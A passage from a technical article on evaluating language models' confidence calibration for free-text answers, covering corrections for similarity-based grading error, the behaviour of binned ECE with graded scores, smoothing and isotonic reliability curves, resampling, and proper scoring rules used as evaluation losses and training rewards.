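A test by Yotkova and colleagues also suggests that similarity scores can differ little between more and less correct answers. They took pairs of answers from different classes of their eight-level scale and checked whether each metric gave the more correct answer the higher score. ROUGE-L did so for 55 per cent of pairs and BERTScore for 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Their own metric, which uses an entailment model, reached 78 per cent. Many pairs came from neighbouring classes, so clearly right and clearly wrong answers may be easier to tell apart than these figures suggest.

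### Working back to the true share right

If m₁ and m₀ are known, the formula can be run backwards. It holds for any model, calibrated or not, once the true share right replaces c. The procedure is as follows:

1. Have people label a random sample of the answers as right or wrong.
2. Average the similarity scores of the right answers to get m₁, and those of the wrong answers to get m₀.
3. In each confidence band, calculate share right = (average similarity − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀).
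4. Compare the result with the band's average confidence.

With m₁ = 0.7 and m₀ = 0.3, the opening example's average similarity of 0.58 gives (0.58 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.70. This equals the share of answers that people judged right, so only the model error of 0.15 remains.

This extends Hanada and Futami's correction for yes-or-no verdicts by replacing the rates at which a judge accepts right and wrong answers with m₁ and m₀. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the yes-or-no version the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

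The weakness of the method is the division by m₁ − m₀, which magnifies every random error in the average similarity. If that average is off by 0.02, the estimated share right is off by 0.05 when the difference between m₁ and m₀ is 0.4, and by 0.20 when it is 0.1. The estimates of m₁ and m₀ contribute errors of their own. Adapting the variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* to graded scores gives

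variance ≈ [v/n + (1 − π)² v₀/n₀ + π² v₁/n₁] / (m₁ − m₀)²

Here n is the number of answers in the band, π is the share of them that are right, and v is the variance of their scores. The checked sample has n₀ wrong answers and n₁ right ones, with score variances v₀ and v₁.

Suppose a band has 100 answers, 90 per cent of them right, and people have checked 140 right and 60 wrong answers across all bands. Similarity averages 0.7 among right answers and 0.3 among wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. The standard error of the estimated share right is then about 0.07. Labelling 18 random answers from the band by hand would be equally precise. Scoring more answers could not bring the standard error below about 0.04, because the checked sample alone contributes that much. If the averages differed by 0.1 instead of 0.4, the standard error would be about 0.25, too large to distinguish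 a calibrated model from a badly overconfident one.

Yes-or-no judges need many human labels too. For the judge with error rates of 30 and 10 per cent, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* finds that about 200 labels give a 95 per cent confidence interval shorter than 0.1, even with unlimited judged answers. That figure assumes the judge accepts 30 per cent of the model's answers, which at these error rates means nearly all its answers are wrong. By the same formula, a model with 70 per cent accepted would need about 540 labels. Both figures are for estimating one overall accuracy, not a separate accuracy in each confidence band. The paper gives a way to reduce the number, which is to label ten answers of each kind first and then sample more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

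The checked sample needs enough wrong answers as well as enough right ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to recommendations that might not exist in a shop's or film site's catalogue. For the film data, one of the two error rates was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected values were below zero. The researchers kept the uncorrected rates as their main result.

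### When similarity depends on more than correctness

Like the version for yes-or-no verdicts, this correction fails if something other than correctness, such as answer length, links similarity to confidence. Suppose a calibrated model's right answers are mostly short at confidence 0.9, where they average a similarity of 0.85, and mostly long at confidence 0.3, where they average 0.5. Wrong answers average 0.3 at both levels. If the checked sample gives m₁ = 0.7 overall, the results are:

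| Confidence | True share right | Average similarity | Estimated share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.795 | 1.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

The estimate of 1.24 is impossible, so an evaluator would notice the problem. The estimate of 0.15 looks plausible, and an evaluator who trusted it would conclude that the model is overconfident by a factor of two.

Writing style can have the same effect, and so can the choice of model. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers (m₁ − m₀ was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's). Gemma came out 12.7 points behind on the judge's raw verdicts. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points,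 with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Errors in automatic grading can also change how confidence measures rank. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) had people grade four models' answers to 300 questions, ranked seven confidence measures by AUROC, and then repeated the ranking with automatic graders. Under the least accurate graders, the measure that was best by the human grades often ranked between fourth and sixth. Ilia and Aziz traced the distortion to correlations between confidence and particular kinds of grading error. Chance may also explain some of the changes in rank, since there were only 100 questions for each combination of model and question type.

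Most published work gives no way to tell how large these errors are. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used automatic graders. Only 14 of those 61 checked the graders against human judgments.

One remedy for a dependence on confidence is to estimate m₁ and m₀ separately in each band. But this requires people to label a random sample from every band, and those labels already show the share right directly. The similarity scores can then only make the estimate more precise. A method called PPI++, which Fiedler also tested, uses them for this purpose. Within a confidence band it would calculate

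share right = share right among checked answers + λ × (average similarity of all answers − average similarity of checked answers)

If 80 per cent of the checked answers are right and their average similarity is 0.60, while all answers in the band average 0.58, the checked answers are probably slightly better than the band as a whole. With λ = 1, PPI++ lowers the estimate to 0.78. It sets λ from the data, and λ goes to zero if similarity carries no information about correctness, leaving only the human labels. PPI++ does not divide by m₁ − m₀. In the biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 that did not include the true lead of 4.8.

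### When the confidence itself is off

Similarity scores cause only part of the gap. Three studies from 2026 show that confidence can also change with features of the prompt or question that have little to do with whether the answer is right.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. They gave models a question and placed a proposed answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways: from the probability of the word "true" when they asked if the answer was correct, as a percentage, and on a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". They tested six open models and included GPT-5.2 in one test. The table shows how much higher the average confidence was when the answer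 appeared as the model's own.

| Test | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | +0.158 | +0.181 | +0.268 |
| MMLU without the options | +0.075 | +0.165 | +0.196 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.094 | +0.080 | +0.109 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | +0.195 | +0.101 | +0.135 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 only | +0.076 | +0.112 | +0.222 |

The proposed answer is the same in both versions, so its correctness and its similarity to any reference are too. The extra confidence therefore adds only to the model error. On MMLU without the options, the percentage method's signed gap would rise by 0.165, whatever the similarity score. The higher confidence was also less accurate, since average ECE rose on every test.

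On the multiple-choice version, the models rated their confidence in each of the four options in turn. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100 per cent. Their sum was 198 to 315 per cent, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 135 to 243 per cent when they appeared as the user's.

This design also means that the model would not have chosen many of its "own" answers. The effect ranged from 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.354 for Qwen3 30B with percentages on MMLU. The two prompts differed in wording as well as in who gave the answer, since one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The researchers suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This lowers confidence, so it should help with overconfident models but could make underconfident ones worse.

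Kim and Kang found that a model's confidence also depends on how a correct answer is written. The question set TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. They inserted one of these forms as the model's guess and let the model write only the probability. They then compared the probabilities for the main reference answer and the first listed alternative, using 1,000 questions and five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

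On average, the models gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the alternative. The difference was 0.152 in the 3,755 cases where the two forms differed and almost zero where they were identical. Across models, the difference ranged from 0.030 for Llama-3-8B to 0.225 for Qwen3.5-9B. Familiarity is a likely reason for the higher confidence, because the main form matched the model's own correct answer in 77 per cent of cases and the alternative in 18 per cent.

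Wording affected confidence more than correctness did in this test. On TriviaQA, the models gave the main form of the right answer only 0.074 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and they gave the alternative form 0.019 less than the wrong answer. They did give low confidence to obvious errors, averaging just 0.18 for answers taken from unrelated questions.

Wording that resembles the reference also raises similarity, so, like length, it could link confidence and similarity among right answers. This risk is probably greatest when a model rates answers it did not write. When a model's own answer was right but differed in form from the main reference, the answer and the reference got almost the same confidence.

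*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* measured how far agreement confidence falls when a question has several right answers. It uses 12,000 questions on six subjects, such as awards, political offices and rivers. Each question has exactly one, two, four or six right answers. The researchers used the same templates throughout, for example asking for one person who received a certain award between two given years, and changed details such as the range of years. Only the number of right answers should therefore differ much between the groups. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

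| Right answers per question | Accuracy | Agreement confidence | Model error | Verbalized confidence | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.513 | +0.033 | 0.948 | +0.468 |
| 2 | 0.554 | 0.489 | −0.065 | 0.947 | +0.393 |
| 4 | 0.599 | 0.402 | −0.197 | 0.931 | +0.332 |
| 6 | 0.617 | 0.359 | −0.258 | 0.923 | +0.306 |

Between questions with one right answer and questions with six, accuracy rises by 14 points while agreement confidence falls by 15. Agreement confidence is nearly calibrated on average for the first group but far too low for the second, so an evaluator who used only questions with one right answer would miss the problem. Verbalized confidence hardly changes and is far too high throughout.

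Agreement fell by 0.154 for the 70-billion-parameter model and by 0.056 for the 8-billion one, which the researchers attribute to the larger model knowing more of the right answers. Agreement confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.80 on questions with one right answer but 0.75 on a mixture of all four groups, because a right answer to a question with many solutions can get less confidence than a wrong answer to a question with one.

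This benchmark lists every right answer, so its accuracy figures are sound. Many test sets list only one, and then the instrument error can hide the model error completely. Suppose each six-answer question had a single reference, and the model's right answers were spread evenly over the six. Exact match would accept only a sixth of them, for an average score of 0.617 / 6 = 0.103. The signed gap would be 0.359 − 0.103 = +0.256, so the model would look overconfident. It is actually underconfident, with a model error of −0.258, but the instrument error of +0.514 outweighs this.

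## How binned calibration error behaves with graded scores

ECE compares averages within bins, so the choice of bins and the number of answers in each can distort the result even when every similarity score is correct.

### From labels to scores

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the usual metrics work when an evaluator can label each answer right or wrong, and fail for open-ended answers. Defining correctness is indeed harder there, but once each answer has a graded score, the calculation of ECE is almost the same:

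1. Sort the answers into bins by confidence.
2. Average the confidences and the scores in each bin.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages.
4. Weight each difference by the bin's share of all answers, and add them up.

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence_b − average score_b|

Binned calibration error computed on graded scores estimates the distance from mean calibration. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses the graded scores directly and thresholds them at 0.5 only to get the labels that AUROC needs. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) also uses graded scores directly, for long responses, where the score is the share of a response's claims that are true.

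Here is an invented example with 100 answers, in which the model states only three confidence values:

| Confidence | Answers | Average score | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 0.88 | −0.08 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.88 | +0.02 | 0.008 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.030 |

With one bin for each value, the ECE is 0.062.

### Equal-width and equal-count bins

Equal-width bins divide the 0-to-1 scale into intervals of equal length, while equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers. Both work poorly when verbalized confidences cluster at a few round numbers.

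With equal-width bins, the ECE can depend on which bin includes a value that lies exactly on an edge. If the bins are 0.2 wide and each includes its upper edge, the answers at 0.8 are in a separate bin from the rest and the ECE is still 0.062. If each bin includes its lower edge instead, all 100 answers fall into the top bin and the ECE drops to 0.014. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) includes the upper edge. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten equal-width bins and includes both edges in its definition, so 0.8 could belong to either of two bins.

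Equal-count bins have to split answers with the same confidence. Five bins of 20 would put 20 of the 30 answers at 0.8 in the lowest bin and the other ten in the next, and which answers go in which bin depends on the sorting routine. This can distort the ECE badly if the routine breaks ties by score. For example, a calibrated model might always report 0.8 and get 80 of 100 answers right. The lowest bin would then hold all 20 wrong answers, with a gap of 0.8, and the other four bins would hold only right answers, with a gap of 0.2 each. The ECE would be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, although the model's true ECE is zero.

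The simplest solution is to give each confidence value its own bin. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) recommends this when a forecaster uses only a few values, as with Finnish rain forecasts issued in multiples of 10 per cent.

Giving each distinct value its own bin doesn't work for confidences computed from token probabilities, because nearly every answer has a different value. A calibrated model's right answers at 0.8 would then have a gap of 0.2 and its wrong ones a gap of 0.8, which again averages 0.32. Arnold and colleagues call this kind of grouping degenerate. Equal-count bins suit such confidences better, because there are few ties to split and the bins still divide the range above 0.9 when most values lie there.

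### Wide bins hide errors

In the example, the calibration error drops from 0.062 to 0.014 because the model is underconfident at 0.8 and overconfident at 1.0, and these errors cancel in a single bin. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the calibration error but never raise it. They also show that, for any choice of bins, the binned error can be zero when the true error is at least 0.49. In each bin of their construction, the model's confidence is too low for half of the cases and too high for the other half.

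They found signs of the same problem in an image classifier tested on 25,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection. With 15 bins the calibration error was about 0.02, and with more bins it was at least twice as high.

Silva Filho and colleagues regrouped the 123 rain forecasts from 1920 to show the effect of bin width. Merging the ten bins into five preserved the main pattern, with the higher forecasts about ten percentage points too low. They judged that two bins lost too much information.

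### Narrow bins turn noise into error

More bins are not always better, because noise also raises the measured error. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got drastically different reliability diagrams.

To estimate the size of this noise, suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 500 answers, 50 in each of ten bins, and that scores differ from confidences by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

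1. The average difference over 50 independent answers has a standard deviation of s / √50.
2. This average is close to normally distributed, and the absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, of its standard deviation.
3. The expected absolute gap in each bin is therefore 0.8 × s / √50.

For right-or-wrong labels s is at most 0.5, which gives 0.056. For graded scores with s = 0.2 it is 0.023. ECE is the average of the ten gaps, so these are also the ECEs to expect from a model whose true ECE is zero. Splitting the same 500 answers more finely makes matters worse:

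| Bins | Answers per bin | Expected ECE, s = 0.5 | Expected ECE, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.080 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.126 | 0.050 |

With ten bins and s = 0.5, a calibrated model would get an ECE above about 0.08 one time in twenty. Reducing the expected ECE to 0.01 would take about 16,000 answers, or about 2,500 if s is 0.2. An s of 0.5 is the worst case, since right-or-wrong labels vary that much only when half the answers are right. If a calibrated model's confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its expected ECE with ten bins of 50 answers is about 0.045.

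Noise inflates ECE more when the true calibration gap is small. With s = 0.5, the measured ECE averages 0.070 if the true gap in every bin is 0.05, and 0.200 if it is 0.20. Noise rarely changes the sign of a large gap, so positive and negative noise balance out. A calibrated model's measured ECE averages 0.056, only 0.014 below that of a model with a gap of 0.05 in every bin.

### Why graded scores are less noisy

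A graded score never varies more than a right-or-wrong label with the same average. If S lies between 0 and 1, then S² is at most S. Writing m for the average score,

variance of S = E[S²] − m² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)

The right-hand side is the variance of a label that is 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise. The two sides are equal only if every score is 0 or 1. Of the two models that always report 0.6, the steady model has a variance of zero and the all-or-nothing model has a variance of 0.24, so only the all-or-nothing model has noise in its ECE.

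This makes ECEs from different correctness functions hard to compare. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated against both an LLM judge's yes-or-no labels and a graded score. With ten bins of 50 answers, its ECE could be 0.056 under the first and 0.023 under the second. Someone who saw only these figures might wrongly conclude that the model's confidence predicts the graded score better. Less noise also doesn't make a score more valid, since a similarity measure that gives every answer nearly the same value has little variance but is a poor measure of correctness.

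Errors can cancel out within long responses, which also have lower variance. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Llama 3 8B wrote biographies, and the confidence in each claim was the share of other sampled biographies that supported it. ECE was 0.100 for single claims and 0.056 for whole responses. A likely reason is that errors on a response's individual claims offset each other before binning.

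### A lower limit that needs no bins

The signed gap gives a minimum for ECE that doesn't depend on the choice of bins. Let g_b be average confidence minus average score in bin b, and w_b the bin's share of the answers. The overall signed gap is the weighted sum of the bins' gaps, and the absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values:

|signed gap| = |Σ w_b × g_b| ≤ Σ w_b × |g_b| = ECE

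Expected calibration error (ECE) is at least the absolute difference between a model's average confidence and its average score. The two are equal unless the model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. For example, a model with an average confidence of 0.85 and an average score of 0.58 has an ECE of at least 0.27, however the evaluator draws the bins.

The same inequality shows that merging bins never raises the ECE of a given set of answers. The ten right-or-wrong answers used to introduce ECE follow this pattern.

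The signed gap also avoids the upward bias, because it takes no absolute values, so positive and negative noise cancel. With 500 independent answers, its 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.044 for s = 0.5 and 0.018 for s = 0.2. But it cannot detect a model that is overconfident on some answers and equally underconfident on others.

### The constant forecast

As with binary scores, giving every answer a confidence equal to the average score brings ECE to zero, but a reviewer then can't use confidence to sort the answers.

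On new answers, the constant is no longer exactly right, but its ECE is still misleadingly low. Suppose someone averages 500 right-or-wrong labels, half of them right, and uses the result as the confidence for 500 similar answers. The expected ECE is about 0.025, while a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidences would get about 0.045 with ten bins of 50. The constant can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it looks better calibrated because a single bin of 500 answers has less noise than ten bins of 50.

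Recalibration can move a model towards this extreme. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined histogram binning, which had looked excellent by calibration error. It replaces each predicted probability with the observed frequency in its bin. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, histogram binning cut the average calibration error of seven classifiers by 86 per cent, but their accuracy fell from 95 to 89 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 78 to 48 per cent. Isotonic regression cut the error on CIFAR-10 by 57 per cent and left accuracy almost unchanged.

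ECE should therefore be reported with a measure of discrimination. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) report both for free-text answers in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. They criticise earlier work on uncertainty about meaning for measuring discrimination but neglecting calibration.

### Subtracting the noise

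Kumar and colleagues correct for noise by estimating it and subtracting it. Their main method, which comes from meteorology, applies to squared gaps. Noise adds the variance of the average score to the expected squared gap, and an evaluator can estimate that variance from the scores themselves. A version for graded scores is

corrected squared error = Σ (n_b / N) × (g_b² − v_b / n_b)

where v_b is the sample variance of the scores in bin b. (If confidences vary within a bin, v_b should be the variance of the differences between score and confidence.) For right-or-wrong labels, v_b / n_b equals share right × (1 − share right) / (n_b − 1), which is the term in the original formula.

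The original right-or-wrong correction would subtract too much if used for graded scores. In a bin of 50 answers with an average confidence of 0.8 and scores that average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the squared gap is 0.0100. The graded correction subtracts 0.0008, leaving a square root of 0.096, while the right-or-wrong correction subtracts 0.0043, leaving a square root of 0.076.

The correction matters most when there are many bins. Going from 10 to 100 bins multiplies the number of answers needed for a reasonable estimate by about ten without the correction, but only by about three with it. The proof assumes that answers are independent and that no bin is nearly empty. The corrected value can be negative by chance, and it still excludes errors that cancel inside a bin.

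ECE has no such simple formula because it uses absolute values. Kumar and colleagues instead simulate new bin averages around the observed ones, measure how much the extra noise raises the ECE on average, and subtract that amount. This correction, which they call a heuristic, brought estimates much closer to the true value in their image experiments, but it removes only part of the bias. For a calibrated model with ten bins of 50 answers and s = 0.5, it lowers the expected ECE from 0.056 to 0.033.

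### Smoothing instead of binning

Binning separates confidences of 0.79 and 0.81 if a bin edge lies between them. Suppose a model always reports 0.5 and is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. If its confidence drops to 0.49 on the right answers and rises to 0.51 on the wrong ones, the ECE with one bin per confidence value jumps to 0.51, though no confidence has changed by more than 0.01.

Błasiok and Nakkiran replace bins with a smooth average, which removes the bin edges. At each point on the confidence scale, they average the differences between outcome and confidence, weighting nearby answers more heavily according to a bell curve of width σ. They then add up the absolute values of these averages along the scale, weighting each by how many answers lie near that point. A wider curve gives a lower error, so the error equals σ at exactly one width, and they report that value. In the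 example, it is about 0.06.

A model's distance from calibration is the smallest average change in confidence that would make it calibrated. The method's result is provably at least half that distance and at most twice its square root. The method assumes that answers with similar confidence can reasonably share information. Its guarantees are for right-or-wrong outcomes, although the formula also accepts graded scores. Because the formula takes absolute values, noise still raises the result for a calibrated model.

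Researchers already use the method for free text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applies it to answers grouped by meaning, with σ fixed at 0.05 so that readers can compare the results with ordinary ECE in bins of that width. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* reports both smoothed and binned errors. The two may often agree. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) found that binned ECE closely tracked a different smoothed version for pre-trained image classifiers.

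Smoothing also doesn't solve the problem of the constant forecast. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that smoothed diagrams don't show how informative the confidences are, which made it hard to compare histogram binning with isotonic regression in the paper's experiments.

### Curves that never fall

Isotonic regression, which can recalibrate confidences, can also choose the bins for a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues sort the answers by confidence and start with each in its own group. Whenever a group has a lower average score than the one before it, they merge the two, and they continue until the averages never fall. If six answers in order of confidence score 0.4, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, the procedure merges the second with the third and the fifth with the sixth. The resulting curve is 0.4, 0.6, 0.6,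 0.6, 0.85 and 0.85.

This curve doesn't require choosing the number or position of bins. In simulations with calibrated forecasts, it was closer to the truth than binned diagrams at every sample size. Gneiting and Resin extend the method to averages of real-valued outcomes, which covers graded scores.

The drawback of isotonic regression is that it assumes the average score never falls as confidence rises. Dimitriadis and colleagues consider this assumption natural, since practitioners usually dismiss a falling curve as an artefact. It is less safe for similarity scores, whose average can really fall as confidence rises, as the ROUGE-L scores of the replies about Canberra showed. The isotonic curve would show such a fall as a flat line.

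Graded scores also make it harder to show how far the curve might stray by chance. For right-or-wrong labels, one can repeatedly draw labels from the stated confidences and plot the range of curves that a calibrated model would produce. For a graded score, a confidence of 0.8 gives only the average, not the spread. Gneiting and Resin therefore reshuffle the observed differences between outcome and forecast, a method they call crude. It assumes that these differences do not depend on the forecast, which cannot hold near the ends of the scale. At a confidence of 1, for example, no score can exceed the confidence.

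### Resampling whole questions

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeating a calculation on many samples drawn from the data with replacement. Kumar and colleagues used 1,000 such samples for their intervals. Ordinary resampling assumes that the answers are independent, but test sets often contain several answers to the same question, and if one is wrong, the others probably are too. In that case, the evaluator should resample whole questions, keeping all the answers to each one together, which assumes only that the questions are independent.

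Suppose a test has 50 questions with ten answers each, and the errors of two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the signed gap is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as for independent answers. The 500 answers estimate the gap as precisely as about 91 independent ones would, and with s = 0.5 the standard error is 0.052 instead of 0.022.

Resampling adds to the upward bias of ECE because each new sample adds noise to the noise already in the original data. For the calibrated model with ten bins of 50 independent answers and s = 0.5, the resampled ECEs would average about 0.08, so an interval taken directly from them would lie well above the true value of zero. The signed gap does not have this upward bias. When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator should draw the same questions for both in each round and record the difference between their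 signed gaps, so that an unusually hard set of questions affects both models.

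## Proper scoring rules for graded scores

ECE compares averages over groups of answers, so it depends on how the evaluator forms the groups, and a constant confidence can bring it close to zero. A *scoring rule* gives each answer a loss based on its confidence and outcome, and the evaluator averages the losses without grouping the answers.

### When a rule is proper

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the lowest expected loss by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, who wanted a score that dishonest forecasters could not exploit. For an answer that is right with probability 0.7, the Brier score, which squares the difference between the confidence c and the label, has an expected value of

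0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c² = (c − 0.7)² + 0.21

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model states confidence c. The expected squared difference between c and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which is lowest at c = 0.7. The expected absolute difference is 0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c = 0.7 − 0.4c, which keeps falling until c = 1. Scoring by absolute difference therefore rewards claims of certainty for any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

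A scoring rule can penalise large errors more heavily and still not be proper. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) identifies which symmetric functions of the difference between label and confidence are proper, and shows that many convex ones are not. With the fourth power, for example, if an answer is right with probability 0.8, reporting a confidence of about 0.61 gives the lowest expected loss.

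Log loss is strictly proper. It is −log c for a right answer given with confidence c and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one, so a single wrong answer with confidence 1 makes the average infinite.

### What each loss rewards when the outcome is a similarity

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues that using the Brier score on free text means reducing each response to a right-or-wrong label. The formula doesn't require this. If S is a graded score with expected value m, then

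E[(c − S)²] = (c − m)² + variance of S

The variance does not depend on c, so the best report is c = m. Log loss also extends to graded scores:

loss = −[S log c + (1 − S) log(1 − c)]

Because S appears only as a multiplier, the expected loss depends on S only through m, and it is again lowest at c = m. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) describes the whole family of losses whose expected value is lowest when c is the mean of S. Each has the form φ(S) − φ(c) − φ′(c)(S − c), where φ is a convex function. Setting φ(x) = x² gives squared error.

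Researchers already use squared error with graded scores. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply it to single sentences whose factual accuracy a grader model rates from 0 to 1. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) averages several people's verdicts into labels between 0 and 1, so it can compute squared error on a full dataset, including cases where people disagree.

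Other losses reward other reports. Absolute error rewards the median score, and the Brier score on thresholded labels rewards the chance of passing the cut-off. Take again an answer that is right with probability 0.9, with a similarity of 0.7 if it is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, so that its expected similarity is 0.66. Under squared error, the two reports 0.66 and 0.9 have these expected losses:

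- Report 0.66: 0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.36² = 0.0144
- Report 0.9: 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.072

The table adds the other losses.

| Loss | Best report | Expected loss of the best report | Expected loss of reporting 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.66 | 0.0144 | 0.072 |
| Log loss | 0.66 | 0.641 | 0.852 |
| Absolute error | 0.70 | 0.040 | 0.240 |
| Brier score, cut-off 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
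| Brier score, cut-off 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.810 |

Under squared error, reporting the true chance of being right, 0.9, gives an expected loss five times that of the best report. The rule is still proper, but for predicting the similarity score rather than whether the answer is right. Only the similarity cut-off of 0.5 makes 0.9 the best report, and only because every right answer passes it and every wrong one fails.

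A mismatch between forecast and loss can also make a bad forecaster rank first. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and three forecasters. The statistician knows the process that generates the data and always predicts the true expected value, the optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean error relative to the forecast |
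|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The statistician wins only under squared error. The asset's value is usually far below its mean, so the pessimist, who ignores the data, does slightly better under absolute error. Gneiting concludes that evaluators should either tell forecasters the loss in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and use a loss that rewards reporting it. For free text, an evaluator who plans to use squared error on similarity should therefore ask the model what similarity score it expects, as Yang and colleagues did with partial credit.

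### Scoring rules as training rewards

The choice of loss matters more when the loss is also used for training, because training pushes the model towards the report that scores best under that loss. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) lists several projects that reward language models with the Brier score or a log loss clipped to stay finite. If the outcome were a similarity score with the averages above, such training would teach a model to report 0.66 for an answer with a 90 per cent chance of being right.

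Models often state confidence in round numbers, so they may be unable to report exactly 0.66. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves that its version of the Brier score for a fixed list of confidence values gives the best expected score to the value closest to the true chance of being right. Squared error on similarity likewise favors the value closest to the expected similarity. With steps of 0.1, the best report in the example is 0.7, which adds only 0.04² = 0.0016 to the expected loss.

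Zhang and colleagues trained two open models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, to add a confidence from 0 to 10 to each sentence. They compared rewards based on log loss, squared error and absolute error, and found that the log-based reward worked best. They attribute this to log loss being a proper scoring rule that heavily penalises confident errors. Being proper can explain why it beat absolute error, but not why it beat squared error, which is also minimised by reporting the expected score. The heavier penalty more plausibly explains the advantage over squared error.

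Many training schemes reward good answers as well as good confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts the Brier loss. If the model honestly reports its chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so better answers have a higher expected reward. With log loss, the expected reward is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which falls until p reaches about 0.27 and stays below zero until about 0.65. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0, therefore has a higher expected reward than one with a 60 per cent chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* notes that earlier experiments with rewards open to this kind of exploitation gave no concrete evidence that it happened on practical datasets.

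With graded scores, a Brier-based reward can favour a worse answer because its score is easier to predict. Suppose the reward is the score minus the squared error of the predicted score. If the prediction is honest, the average reward is the expected score minus the variance of the score. An answer that always scores 0.4 then gets 0.40, while one that scores 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise gets an average of only 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36.

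### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

An average loss can be split into parts that show why a model did badly, which the average alone does not show. We write r(c) for the average score of answers with confidence c, and s̄ for the average score of all answers.

1. The difference between confidence and score is (C − r(C)) + (r(C) − S). At each confidence level the second bracket averages zero, so the product of the two brackets also averages zero, and E[(C − S)²] = E[(C − r(C))²] + E[(r(C) − S)²].
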